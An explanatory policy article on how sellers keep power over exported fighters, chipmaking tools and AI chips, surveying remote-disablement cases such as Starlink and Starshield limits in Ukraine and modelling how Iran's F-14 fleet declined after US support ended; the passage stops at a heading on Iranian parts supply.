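# Remote disablement and supplier dependence in exported weapons, chipmaking tools and AI chips

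## What equipment still needs from its seller after delivery

Advanced equipment usually still depends on its seller after delivery. A fighter aircraft, a chipmaking machine or an artificial intelligence (AI) chip still needs some mix of spare parts, repairs at the maker's own plant, software updates, operating data and trained technicians, and its owner often needs permission to modify or resell it. Whoever provides these keeps some power over the equipment after it is sold.

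That power became a public issue in Europe in March 2025, after the US government abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom asked whether it could also switch off the American fighters that European air forces fly. The TWZ defence news article *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* responded to those stories. The stories raise two questions: what a seller can do to equipment after delivery, and whether that power has changed what buyers do. The first depends largely on *endurance*, which is how long equipment stays useful after the seller's support ends. The second concerns *supplier leverage*, the seller's ability to change a buyer's policy by disabling equipment, withdrawing support, or threatening to do either. A seller might be able to ground a fleet but gain no leverage from threatening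 to do so.

### A fighter aircraft after the sale

The F-35, a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies, depends on its seller in almost every way that equipment can. Air forces usually own their spare parts, but F-35 operators do not. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described a single global pool of parts that the prime contractor manages and that the US services, their foreign partners and other customers share. The partners "buy access to the spares", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the programme decided in 2012 that the US government owns any part not installed on an aircraft.

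When a component fails, the squadron often cannot open it. Many parts, especially the boxes that hold critical electronics, are sealed for export control, and the operator has to send them to designated plants in the United States or a few other countries. TWZ adds that the operator's own country lacks the knowledge base to repair them, and that the stealth coating needs its own specialised facilities.

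Foreign operators depend partly on Lockheed Martin itself, and so do the US armed forces. The company kept the rights to much of the aircraft's technical data, and GAO found in 2025 that US maintainers could not repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help because they lacked the data. Frank Kendall, when he was US Air Force Secretary, called it a "serious mistake" to have let the company own the aircraft's technical baseline, which gave it control of modifications and upgrades.

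Equipment also needs new software from its seller. US Air Force officials blamed part of the fall in readiness in fiscal year 2025 on new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. Before a flight, the operator loads *mission data files*, which contain the data on threats and emitters that an F-35 uses to identify and avoid enemy defences. A US Air Force unit programs and tests these files for foreign customers, who pay for the work. The files reach the aircraft through its logistics network, ALIS, or its successor, ODIN.

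Even with this support, US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. This share, called the mission capable rate, was 67 percent in 2021. The programme office named slow depot repair and difficulty in buying parts as root causes. TWZ predicted that a foreign operator without access to the pool could keep some jets flying with its remaining stock and parts from its other aircraft, but that its fleet would decline quickly. This forecast is based on the known shortages, since no operating F-35 fleet has yet been completely cut off.

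### Lithography machines and AI chips

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the next most advanced uses deep ultraviolet light that passes through a thin layer of water (immersion DUV). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. According to ASML's *Customer Support*, a stoppage costs a chip factory thousands of euros a minute, and the company has more than 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 machines, about two for each. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers and, according to the same source, meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within a day.

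ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, but a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales that year came from servicing and upgrading machines already in customers' factories, according to its *Strategic report*. This revenue grew by 26 percent, twice as fast as sales of new systems. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth mainly to the rising number of machines in use, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to EUV machines. ASML also rebuilds and resells about 30 old machines a year at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. Powers (2023), writing for ASML, described this work and credited it with keeping about 95 percent of one early series going. That figure is evidence that machines can last a long time with the maker's help, but it doesn't show how long they last without it.

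An AI chip is a processor that performs in parallel the many multiplications needed to train and run AI models. It has almost nothing to adjust or lubricate, and a chip that fails normally has to be replaced rather than repaired. The owner depends on the maker mostly for software, namely firmware (the low-level code on the device), drivers (which let a computer's operating system use the chip) and libraries that programmers build on. An owner who stops receiving updates can generally keep using the chip with the old versions, but loses security fixes, speed improvements and compatibility with newer programs. Some proposals would deliberately change this. Under one, *offline licensing*, a chip would work only while it held a valid, renewable digital licence.

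### Four things a seller can do

Dependence of this kind gives a seller, or the seller's government, four instruments:

- *Remote disablement* means stopping delivered equipment, or one of its functions, by a command from a distance without the operator's consent. The popular name is a "kill switch".
- *Withdrawal of support* means ending the parts, repairs, software updates, data or technicians that equipment needs, so that it degrades over time.
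- A *use restriction* is a technical or contractual limit on where, when or how the owner may use working equipment. US policy on the F-35 contains one: most foreign operators may not run their own independent tests of mission data outside the continental United States.
- *End-use monitoring* consists of checks by the exporting state that the buyer holds and uses equipment as agreed.

| Instrument | Speed | Can the seller reverse it? | Does the buyer notice? | Must the seller act? |
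|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disablement | Immediate, once the command arrives | Yes, if the design allows for a second command | At once when it happens; the capability may stay secret until then | Yes |
| Withdrawal of support | Weeks to years | Yes, though stocks and skills take time to rebuild | Slowly; it can look like an ordinary shortage | No, it only stops supplying |
| Use restriction | In force from delivery | Yes, by a waiver or a change to the software | A contract term is plain; a technical limit may not be | Once, to set the limit, and again to enforce a contract |
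| End-use monitoring | Periodic; stops nothing by itself | Nothing to reverse | Yes, when inspectors visit | Yes, for as long as the checks go on |

Remote disablement requires someone to build a channel into the equipment before the sale, and an enemy who finds that channel may be able to use it too. Withdrawing support requires no such preparation. TWZ found no evidence of a dedicated kill switch in the F-35 but considered this almost irrelevant, because the jets would still become unusable without support, though not as quickly.

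Withdrawal of support is also easier to deny than remote disablement. A 2025 study by the F-35's main contractor found 48 parts for which suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand, and GAO notes that some of them, such as the canopy, are among the main reasons aircraft cannot fly. A foreign air force that was last in line for these parts would have trouble telling whether a political decision or a production problem had caused the delay. Offline licensing would combine features of withdrawal and remote disablement. The seller would stop renewing the chip's license, as in a withdrawal of support, but the chip would stop working on a fixed date and both sides would know why.

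### Government and commercial arms sales

The United States is the world's largest arms supplier, and its law gives foreign buyers two main ways to buy weapons. They differ in who supplies the weapons, and therefore in who can stop supplying them.

Under the Foreign Military Sales programme, a foreign state buys equipment from the US government, which takes it from its own stocks or orders it from a manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes the process. The buyer sends a letter of request, and the Defense Department drafts a letter of offer and acceptance that fixes the terms. Meanwhile, the State Department decides whether the sale suits US policy, and Congress receives notice of sales that meet certain criteria. Ordering begins once the buyer has signed the offer and paid a deposit.

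The *Foreign Military Sales FAQ* from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the programme, describes a "total package approach" in which a major system comes with training, spares and other help for its first few years. For later years the buyer can place a blanket order, a sum of money against which it requisitions spares and repairs as needed, or join a cooperative arrangement that promises long-term supply in return for an initial investment. The US government is the buyer's supplier for all of this.

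In a direct commercial sale, the foreign buyer contracts with the company, not the US government. The contract may or may not include spares and training. The company generally needs a US licence to export, and the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) notes that the State Department may deny, suspend, amend or revoke a licence when law or policy requires. An export licence lasts at most four years, and an agreement covering services and technical data lasts up to ten before it needs an extension, so a buyer that plans to operate an aircraft for thirty years will need repeated approvals. For cooperative programmes such as the F-35, the department can replace case-by-case licences with one long-term authorisation under strict conditions.

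The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of commercial sales in fiscal year 2025, compared with $104.4 billion for the government programme (a total reported by Legis1 that includes transfers at US expense). The two sums measure different things, because the commercial figure counts the value of licences, not actual deliveries (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023, *Transfer of Defense Articles*).

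Buyers on both routes accept conditions on end use and on transfer to others. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) sorts the conditions in government sales into purpose, transfer and security. The buyer promises to use the equipment only for authorised purposes, to transfer it to nobody without permission, and to guard it properly. Under the wording in DSCA's manual, the buyer needs the US president's prior consent, given by the State Department, for any use not already authorised, and must provide substantially the same degree of security as the United States does. If an agreement names no purposes, those in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 apply, including internal security and legitimate self-defence.

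If the president or Congress finds that a buyer has substantially violated these promises, the buyer becomes ineligible for further transfers until the president determines that the violation has ceased and accepts assurances that it will not recur. Two end-use monitoring programmes inspect for breaches, Golden Sentry for government sales and Blue Lantern for commercial ones. They add to the seller's power mainly because a breach they find can lead to a cut-off of supply.

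### Re-export control

A state can also impose *re-export controls*, which require its permission before an item moves from one foreign country to another. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls for chips, chipmaking tools and other goods with both civil and military uses. As of April 2026, Part 734 of the BIS regulations, which defines their scope, lists three main grounds for jurisdiction.

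Origin is the simplest basis for US jurisdiction. An American item stays within that jurisdiction wherever it is, so a firm in one foreign country that resells an American chip to a customer in another may need a US licence.

A foreign product also falls under US export rules if controlled American components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a short list of countries under the strictest controls. Under these thresholds, a $100 million foreign machine with $20 million of controlled American parts would be covered only if it were going to one of the listed countries. For some chipmaking tools bound for China or another country under a US arms embargo, there is no minimum, and a single American integrated circuit can be enough, with exceptions.

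One of these zero thresholds covers a class of lithography equipment for making advanced chips. It does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has the same equipment on its own control list. Japan added immersion lithography equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did so in September 2024.

US export jurisdiction extends furthest when it is based on technology. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, an item with no American parts may still fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. Each rule also specifies the destinations or buyers that trigger it, and one of the buyer-based rules expressly covers wafers, finished or unfinished. The United States can therefore control a chip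 made in an Asian factory because of the machines used there.

Whether a sale under the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The regulations cover software, technology and physical goods, so they can govern the servicing of a machine as well as its sale. The owner of a Dutch lithography machine may therefore depend on decisions by ASML, the Dutch government and the US government.

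## Remote disablement: definition and confirmed cases

Export rules give a government legal power over delivered equipment, but an owner willing to accept the penalty can break them and keep the equipment running. Remote disablement removes that choice only if four conditions hold at once.

Remote disablement requires a *channel* that carries the command to the equipment, such as a mobile or satellite connection, an internet link or an automatic software update. The channel need not be open all the time. If a device has to check in with its maker at intervals, the maker can stop it by changing the reply to the next check.

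The sender also needs technical *authority*, meaning that the equipment accepts the command as genuine. This normally requires a password, a cryptographic key or an administrator's account. The maker usually holds these, so a government that wants equipment stopped has to persuade or compel the maker. An intruder using stolen credentials would be carrying out a cyberattack, which gives the seller no power over the buyer.

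The command must then stop a function that the operator needs. Many machines send temperatures, mileage or fault codes to their makers, but a link that only carries such data cannot stop anything.

Finally, the operator must have no *override*, or none that works in time. For example, a farmer will miss the harvest if a specialist needs weeks to get a locked harvester running.

### Farm machinery and solar inverters

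In spring 2022 Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealership and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, the thieves then found that they could not use the equipment because it had been locked remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) reported that the dealer, Agrotek, had locked it. GPS on the machines showed them near the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. According to World Agritech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022), the thieves had reportedly found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, and could still have sold the harvesters for parts.

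If the account is right, the case meets all four conditions, although the override was still in doubt when the story appeared. But as DW pointed out, the whole account comes from one Ukrainian businessman, whom CNN did not name. The trade press repeated CNN's story without checking it independently, so the additional articles add little evidence. The story is plausible, since a dealer has good reason to lock stolen stock, but nobody outside the dealer's circle has publicly confirmed that a harvester failed to start.

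There is more evidence about the solar inverters that stopped working in the United States in November 2024. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, makes inverters under its own name and supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. heise online's *Photovoltaics* reported that some Deye units had stopped working and displayed a message to contact the dealer. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* added that units without an internet connection kept working.

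Deye denied having "remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". It told heise online that its contracts forbid distributors to sell uncertified models in the United States, and that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised. If the check fails, the inverter automatically displays a warning. Deye said this had happened to only a few units, all in the United States, which is a narrower account than BornCity's.

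Deye denied that a person had sent a command, but it confirmed that it had built in a check that owners do not control. Its account mentions only a warning, whereas owners reported losing power. If BornCity is right that offline units were unaffected, the check probably depended on a connection to Deye, and the company could decide in advance which units would fail it. Such an automatic rule has the same effect on the owner as a command. The inverters apparently kept working when they lost contact with Deye, whereas an AI chip under offline licensing would stop working.

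Neither company told heise online that anyone had unlocked the units. Deye advised owners to contact their vendor or Deye itself to obtain regulatory approval. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. The American company EG4 Electronics (2024) issued a statement with its partner Luxpowertek about the "unauthorized disabling of inverters". EG4 noted that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which would suggest Deye was protecting a commercial arrangement as well as enforcing safety rules. However, EG4 was competing for the same customers, so its reading needs some caution.

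A separate episode in Germany shows how hard it can be for owners to block a manufacturer's remote access. Deye sent a firmware update to its small "balcony" solar inverters, and it arrived even where owners had blocked a particular internet address in their firewalls. Some inverters then stopped supplying electricity, apparently mainly those without the external relay box that Deye had supplied to meet a German safety standard, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*. Nothing suggests that Deye meant to punish anyone, but owners had no easy way to tell a faulty update from a deliberate shutdown.

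### Microsoft and Nayara

On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in a new round of sanctions against Russia. A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, which cut off employees' Outlook email and Teams accounts, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, but this did not restore access to its old messages.

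On 28 July Nayara announced that it was suing Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It complained that Microsoft was blocking Nayara's access to its own data and to products for which it held "fully paid-up licences" (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The court issued a notice to Microsoft the same day. Two days later Microsoft confirmed that it had restored the services and said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Union (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to act.

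The Nayara shutdown is the best documented, since both sides acknowledged it. It is a borderline case of remote disablement, because Microsoft stopped an online service running on its own servers and did not touch Nayara's machinery. Nayara did cut production at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The case shows that a supplier may cut off a customer in a third country because of another government's sanctions, and that the customer can sometimes reverse the decision through the courts of its own country.

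### The Oslo bus test

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested whether manufacturers could remotely disable its electric buses, though nobody had yet done so. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. Through a mobile connection that used a Romanian SIM card, it could reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, so it had no comparable channel.

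The test showed that the maker controlled a remote connection to the bus and could stop one of its functions. However, the bus connected to the outside through a single point, and removing the SIM card cut the connection at once, according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*. This would mainly protect an operator that removed the cards before a shutdown, because removing one afterwards would not necessarily restart the bus. Without the cards, the operator would lose remote updates and diagnostics.

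Press accounts sometimes did not clearly distinguish stopping a bus remotely from driving it remotely. Ruter, which had more than 100 Yutong buses, said that nobody could operate them remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Movia, a Danish transport company, cited Norwegian advisers who had concluded that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Both statements are consistent with the finding that Yutong had access to the power system.

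Yutong's remote access to its buses does not show that it ever intended to disable them. Makers of vehicles with electronic controls have an ordinary reason to want such access, since remote diagnosis and updates save a trip to the workshop. The advisers told Movia that the problem concerned all vehicles and devices with this kind of electronics, not just Chinese buses. Ruter also found that Yutong had not hidden the systems well, whereas a company planning a secret means of deactivation would be expected to hide them (electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025)). Evidence of intent would be something like a concealed command with no use in maintenance, an instruction to staff, or an actual shutdown. A buyer may still want to block remote access, because a maker's intentions can change after the sale and its government may be able to give it orders.

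### Limits on equipment that still works

In some disputed cases the seller limits equipment without disabling it. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed US officials, that the Pentagon had modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire the long-range ATACMS missile. The launchers still fired their usual rockets. On this account, technicians made the change before delivery and no later command was needed, so it was a use restriction and not remote disablement. Ukraine received ATACMS and fired them in October 2023, so either someone had reversed the modification or the crews used other launchers.

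Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is harder to classify. Its terminals work only where and how SpaceX's network allows, so a decision about coverage can disable a terminal that the user already holds. Ukrainian forces have relied on the service since 2022. *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation carried by Mint, cites three people familiar with the order. It reports that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told staff to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals around 30 September. A Ukrainian military official, an adviser to the armed forces and two others described a sudden loss of communications. The official and the adviser said this caused an attempted encirclement at the town of Beryslav to fail. SpaceX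 called the reporting inaccurate without specifying any error. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted.

If the Reuters account is correct, this was remote disablement in the full sense. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had earlier said that he switched off coverage in Crimea, and Musk replied that there had been none in the area, as TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk’tan savaşın dengesini değiştiren emir* recounts. If Musk is right, he declined to extend a service, which may cause a military operation to fail but doesn't disable anything that had been working.

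SpaceX has acknowledged other limits. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for offensive purposes, though she gave no details (B1TV's *Firma SpaceX a lui Elon Musk interzice Kievului să folosească tehnologia Starlink*). In 2026, after Russian forces had fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones, Ukraine asked the company for help. Musk and Ukraine's defence minister announced a speed limit, under which terminals in Ukraine that exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes would reboot (Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*, 2026). SpaceX also restricted service in Ukraine to verified terminals on an approved list (Lapaiev's *Ukraine Responds to Russia’s Starlink Use*, 2026), and Russian forces lost their access.

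This is the clearest public case of a supplier deliberately disabling hardware that someone else held. The terminals, like the locked harvesters and the Deye inverters, belonged to people the supplier considered unauthorised. The speed limit also applied to Ukraine's own commercial terminals, making them of little use on fast-moving drones. For those drones, Ukraine relied on Starshield, SpaceX's military service.

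### The Starshield speed cap

Starshield uses the same satellites as Starlink but has separate fees and terms, stronger encryption and dedicated terminals. The US government provides it to Ukraine, whose forces began moving their communications and drone control onto it in December 2024. Ukraine used it for drone strikes behind the front line and for its newest interceptors, which chased Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

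On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above about 160 km/h (100 mph). Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, disclosed the change on 14 October and said Ukrainian forces had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Ten days later, Ukraine's Defence Ministry reported that connections were working above 400 km/h again. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) quotes Zelensky thanking members of Congress, the State Department and President Donald Trump. Drone units encountered the cap again from 10 November, and by the end of the month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two Ukrainian military sources in the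 Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

Whether the speed limit counts as remote disablement depends on the function in question. It barely affected stationary terminals. Strike drones could still fly below the limit, although Russian air defences could shoot them down more easily. Interceptors lost the connection at the speeds they needed, which Ukrainian sources put at 450 km/h or more. The limit therefore remotely stopped an essential function of the interceptors but only restricted the use of strike drones. Unlike the reported HIMARS modification, it was imposed on equipment already in use.

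It is unclear who ordered it. The main accounts, in Arizona Daily Star's *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* and TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), contradict one another.

| Who gave the account | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Two US officials and one Western official, unnamed, to Reuters | Someone inside the White House |
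| Unnamed US officials and others, to the *Wall Street Journal* | Musk personally |
| Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president |
| Trump | Perhaps nobody; not himself, and he thought not Musk |
| Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | SpaceX and Musk decide such matters, not the White House |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | Not the Pentagon, which had issued no directive |
| SpaceX | Nobody; it blamed a technical problem |

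The two press investigations conflict less than they seem to. Reuters reported that Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but its sources did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who carried it out (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A senior US official denied only that the president had made such a request, and the White House did not respond when Reuters asked about other officials. One of the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that Trump and Musk had spoken before the restriction, while some officials insisted that Musk had acted alone, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). Musk may have given the instruction after talking to the administration, but neither newsroom has published a document that settles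 this.

SpaceX's explanation fits the facts poorly. The *Wall Street Journal* reports, in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, that full speed returned after Trump asked Musk to restore the service. A fault would also be unlikely to follow the edge of occupied territory. Technical trouble may have added to the restriction, since some operators reached 200 km/h over occupied areas and others lost the connection at low speeds. Beskrestnov also distinguished the cap from a set of communication outages, which SpaceX fixed while leaving the cap in place.

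The motive is also uncertain. Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and to accept concessions in peace talks, and Beskrestnov called the restriction partly political. But the drones that attacked the refineries did not use Starshield, which does not operate over Russia. Hegseth suggested the problem was the terms of service that Ukraine had to meet (The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military*).

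Ukraine first publicised the cap, which Beskrestnov said could not have stayed secret with so many units using the service. He told the Associated Press that Ukraine had opened talks with SpaceX and the Pentagon and looked into a more expensive Starshield package for aircraft, which has no speed limit (KSAT's *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026)). Zelensky raised the issue with Rubio. Some interceptor crews went back to older radio links. Strike units flew more slowly, relayed signals from drone to drone, used mobile phone networks or, for a few valuable missions, used the Israeli satellite provider HiSKY. One manufacturer introduced a drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the cap. None of these was an adequate substitute. Ukraine also pressed for talks on renewing its Starshield agreement, which runs out in mid-2027 (Digi24's *Kievul insistă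 pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* (2026)).

### Ranking the proof

These cases rest on four kinds of proof, which are listed here from strongest to weakest as evidence that a seller can disable equipment.

1. *Demonstration.* Someone sends the command, in a test or in earnest, and observers see the equipment stop. This shows that all four conditions hold. The block on Russian Starlink terminals comes closest, because SpaceX and Ukraine announced it and its effect was visible on the battlefield.
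2. *Inspection.* Independent engineers examine the equipment and trace what the channel can reach, as Ruter did. Inspection shows capability, but can miss a function that the engineers did not know to look for.
3. *Admission.* The party in control concedes that it can disable equipment or has done so. Admissions carry weight because they usually go against the speaker's commercial interest, but the speaker chooses how much to reveal. Shotwell's had no technical detail, and Deye's came with a denial.
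4. *Anonymous report.* Journalists relay what unnamed people have told them. Such people may know more than anyone who speaks publicly, but readers cannot judge their access or motives. Several sources with separate knowledge are better than one, so the Kherson report is stronger than the story of the harvesters.

The ranking of evidence changes if the question is who disabled the equipment and why. An admission is then more useful than an inspection, because examining a circuit board cannot reveal who gave an order. Even an anonymous source may be more useful than an engineer.

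A denial is weaker evidence than any of these, because it cannot show that a capability is absent. A company that can disable its customers' equipment has a commercial reason to deny it, and whoever issues the denial may not know what every engineer, subcontractor or government agency has added. A denial can also be accurate but narrower than what customers care about, as Deye's was. In March 2025 Musk promised that Starlink terminals would never be switched off, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy, and that SpaceX would not use them as a bargaining chip (Kauno diena's *Susikivirčijęs su Lenkija Muskas žada, kad Ukraina galės naudotis „Starlink*). The Reuters report on Kherson came out later that year, and the Starshield cap followed in 2026.

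Official denials of a kill switch in the F-35 have the same limitation. An independent inspection that found nothing would be better evidence, but only for the version inspected. If the maker can still send software updates, it could add a kill switch later. A seller can prove that a kill switch exists by demonstrating it once, but a buyer who wants assurance that there is none has to keep checking or remove the update channel.

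## Withdrawal of support and how long equipment lasts without it

An owner that removes the update channel is safe from a remote command but still needs parts, repairs and trained people. If the seller stops providing them, the equipment at first runs on what its owner already has, then usually declines in a recognisable order.

The owner first uses up its spares. An aircraft that lacks one essential part cannot fly, however many other spares remain, so the first essential part to run out matters more than the total number of spares. Mechanics then strip some machines for parts to keep others working, which air forces call *cannibalisation*. This works best when machines have failed for different reasons. If ten aircraft each lack a different part, mechanics can strip one to get the other nine flying, but stripping one doesn't help if all ten lack the same part.

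Software and data also go out of date, so equipment tends to lose particular functions before it stops working entirely. A fighter can take off with a broken radar, so a fleet that still flies may be less capable in combat than it appears.

### A model of availability

*Availability* is the share of a fleet that can work at a given time. In a simple model, it stays constant until stocks run out and then falls by a fixed proportion each month:

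A(t) = A0 until time τ, and A(t) = A0·e^(−λ(t−τ)) after it.

Here A0 is availability when support ends, t is the number of months since then, τ (tau) is the month in which stocks run out, and λ (lambda) is the monthly rate of decline.

Suppose that 60 percent of a fleet is available, stocks last six months, and availability then decays exponentially at a rate λ of 5 percent a month. Availability halves in ln 2/λ, or about 14 months, so it reaches 30 percent about 20 months after the cut-off. These numbers are illustrative, but varying them shows what an owner can do to keep the fleet available for longer.

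| Case | τ (months) | λ (per month) | Months until availability halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice the stock | 12 | 5% | 26 |
| Half the rate of decline | 6 | 2.5% | 34 |
| Both | 12 | 2.5% | 40 |

An owner can raise τ by stockpiling parts or using the equipment less, because τ is the stock of the part that runs out first divided by the number used each month. Smuggling and local manufacture lower λ, because each part they supply keeps a machine working that would otherwise have stopped.

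Endurance ends when availability falls below the level the owner needs. If that level is Amin, endurance is τ + ln(A0/Amin)/λ. In the starting example, an air force that needs 20 percent of its aircraft has an endurance of 28 months, eight months longer than one that needs 30 percent.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

The F-14 Tomcat was a US Navy fighter with a powerful radar and the long-range Phoenix missile. The only other country to fly it was Iran, a close American ally under the Shah. Iran received 79, along with a maintenance package, ten years of spare parts and pilot training, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). After the Islamic Revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979 and students seized the US embassy that November, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

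By September 1980, less than a year after the embassy seizure, only about 30 of Iran's 76 remaining F-14s were operational, according to the US Central Intelligence Agency's assessment *Iran's Air Force* (1984). With ten years of spares, the model would predict a long period of constant availability, but Iran had run short of skilled people before it ran short of parts. American technicians had left, and an Iranian pilot told Air & Space Magazine in *Persian Cats* that many Iranian technicians had gone with them and that the new regime had jailed others and murdered several. An owner therefore has to work out τ for people as well as for parts.

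The CIA's *Iran* (1980), written that May, forecast that few if any of the F-14s would be airworthy after the end of the year if they kept deteriorating at the same rate. The forecast was badly wrong. When Iraq invaded in September, Iran had a reason to repair aircraft that it had neglected and even considered selling. It released pilots from prison and had about a dozen F-14s on patrol within days of the first clashes. The CIA had assumed a constant rate of decline, as the model does, but the rate depended partly on how much effort Iran put into keeping the aircraft flying.

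The number of F-14s Iran kept flying after that is disputed. The main sources for the war years are the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), which counted aircraft on reconnaissance images, and Air & Space Magazine, which drew on interviews with Iranian pilots. Most estimates for later years come from the press, including The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) and The War Zone's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026).

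| Date | F-14s operational | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| December 1983 | 14–20 | CIA, from imagery |
| July 1984 | 10–15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | 40 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1980–1988 | 20–30 | Farzin Nadimi, a defence analyst, in Michigan Public |
| 2019 | About 24 | The trade publication FlightGlobal, in The National Interest |
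| Recent years | From a handful to 25 | The War Zone |
| Early 2026 | About 10 | Tom Cooper, an aviation historian, in Michigan Public |

The largest gap is for 1984, when the magazine's figure is more than twice the CIA's. The CIA probably missed some aircraft, because it saw none of the usual activity around fighters kept in shelters and assumed they were out of service. The pilots, however, had an interest in presenting their force as strong, and Air & Space Magazine notes that people repeatedly tampered with Iranian air force records. The magazine also reports that about 40 percent of the fleet was combat-ready on average, which would be roughly 28 aircraft and match Nadimi's range.

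The sources also disagree about why Iran's aircraft were grounded. The CIA gave restrictions on American spare parts a "key role", while Air & Space Magazine blames intensive flying and a lack of qualified mechanics, and denies that parts were the problem. The embargo cannot account for the whole decline, because the revolution also had a large effect. The CIA estimated that the regime had purged more than a third of Iran's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war, and reported that ground staff had sabotaged aircraft.

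By the CIA's figures, the number of operational F-14s fell by between half and two-thirds in 46 months, or 1.5 to 2.4 percent a month, which is much slower than in the illustrative example. If the decline had continued even at 1.5 percent a month, only about two F-14s would have been flying by 1995, but FlightGlobal still counted about 24 in 2019. The average decline from 30 aircraft in 1980 to about ten in early 2026 was only 0.2 percent a month.

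A small but steady supply of parts could explain why the decline slowed so much. Suppose each flying aircraft needs c scarce parts a month and the owner can smuggle, make or repair s of them. This supply can keep s/c aircraft flying, so a larger fleet shrinks towards that number rather than zero. The number flying falls again as the aircraft age and need more parts.

### How Iran obtained parts

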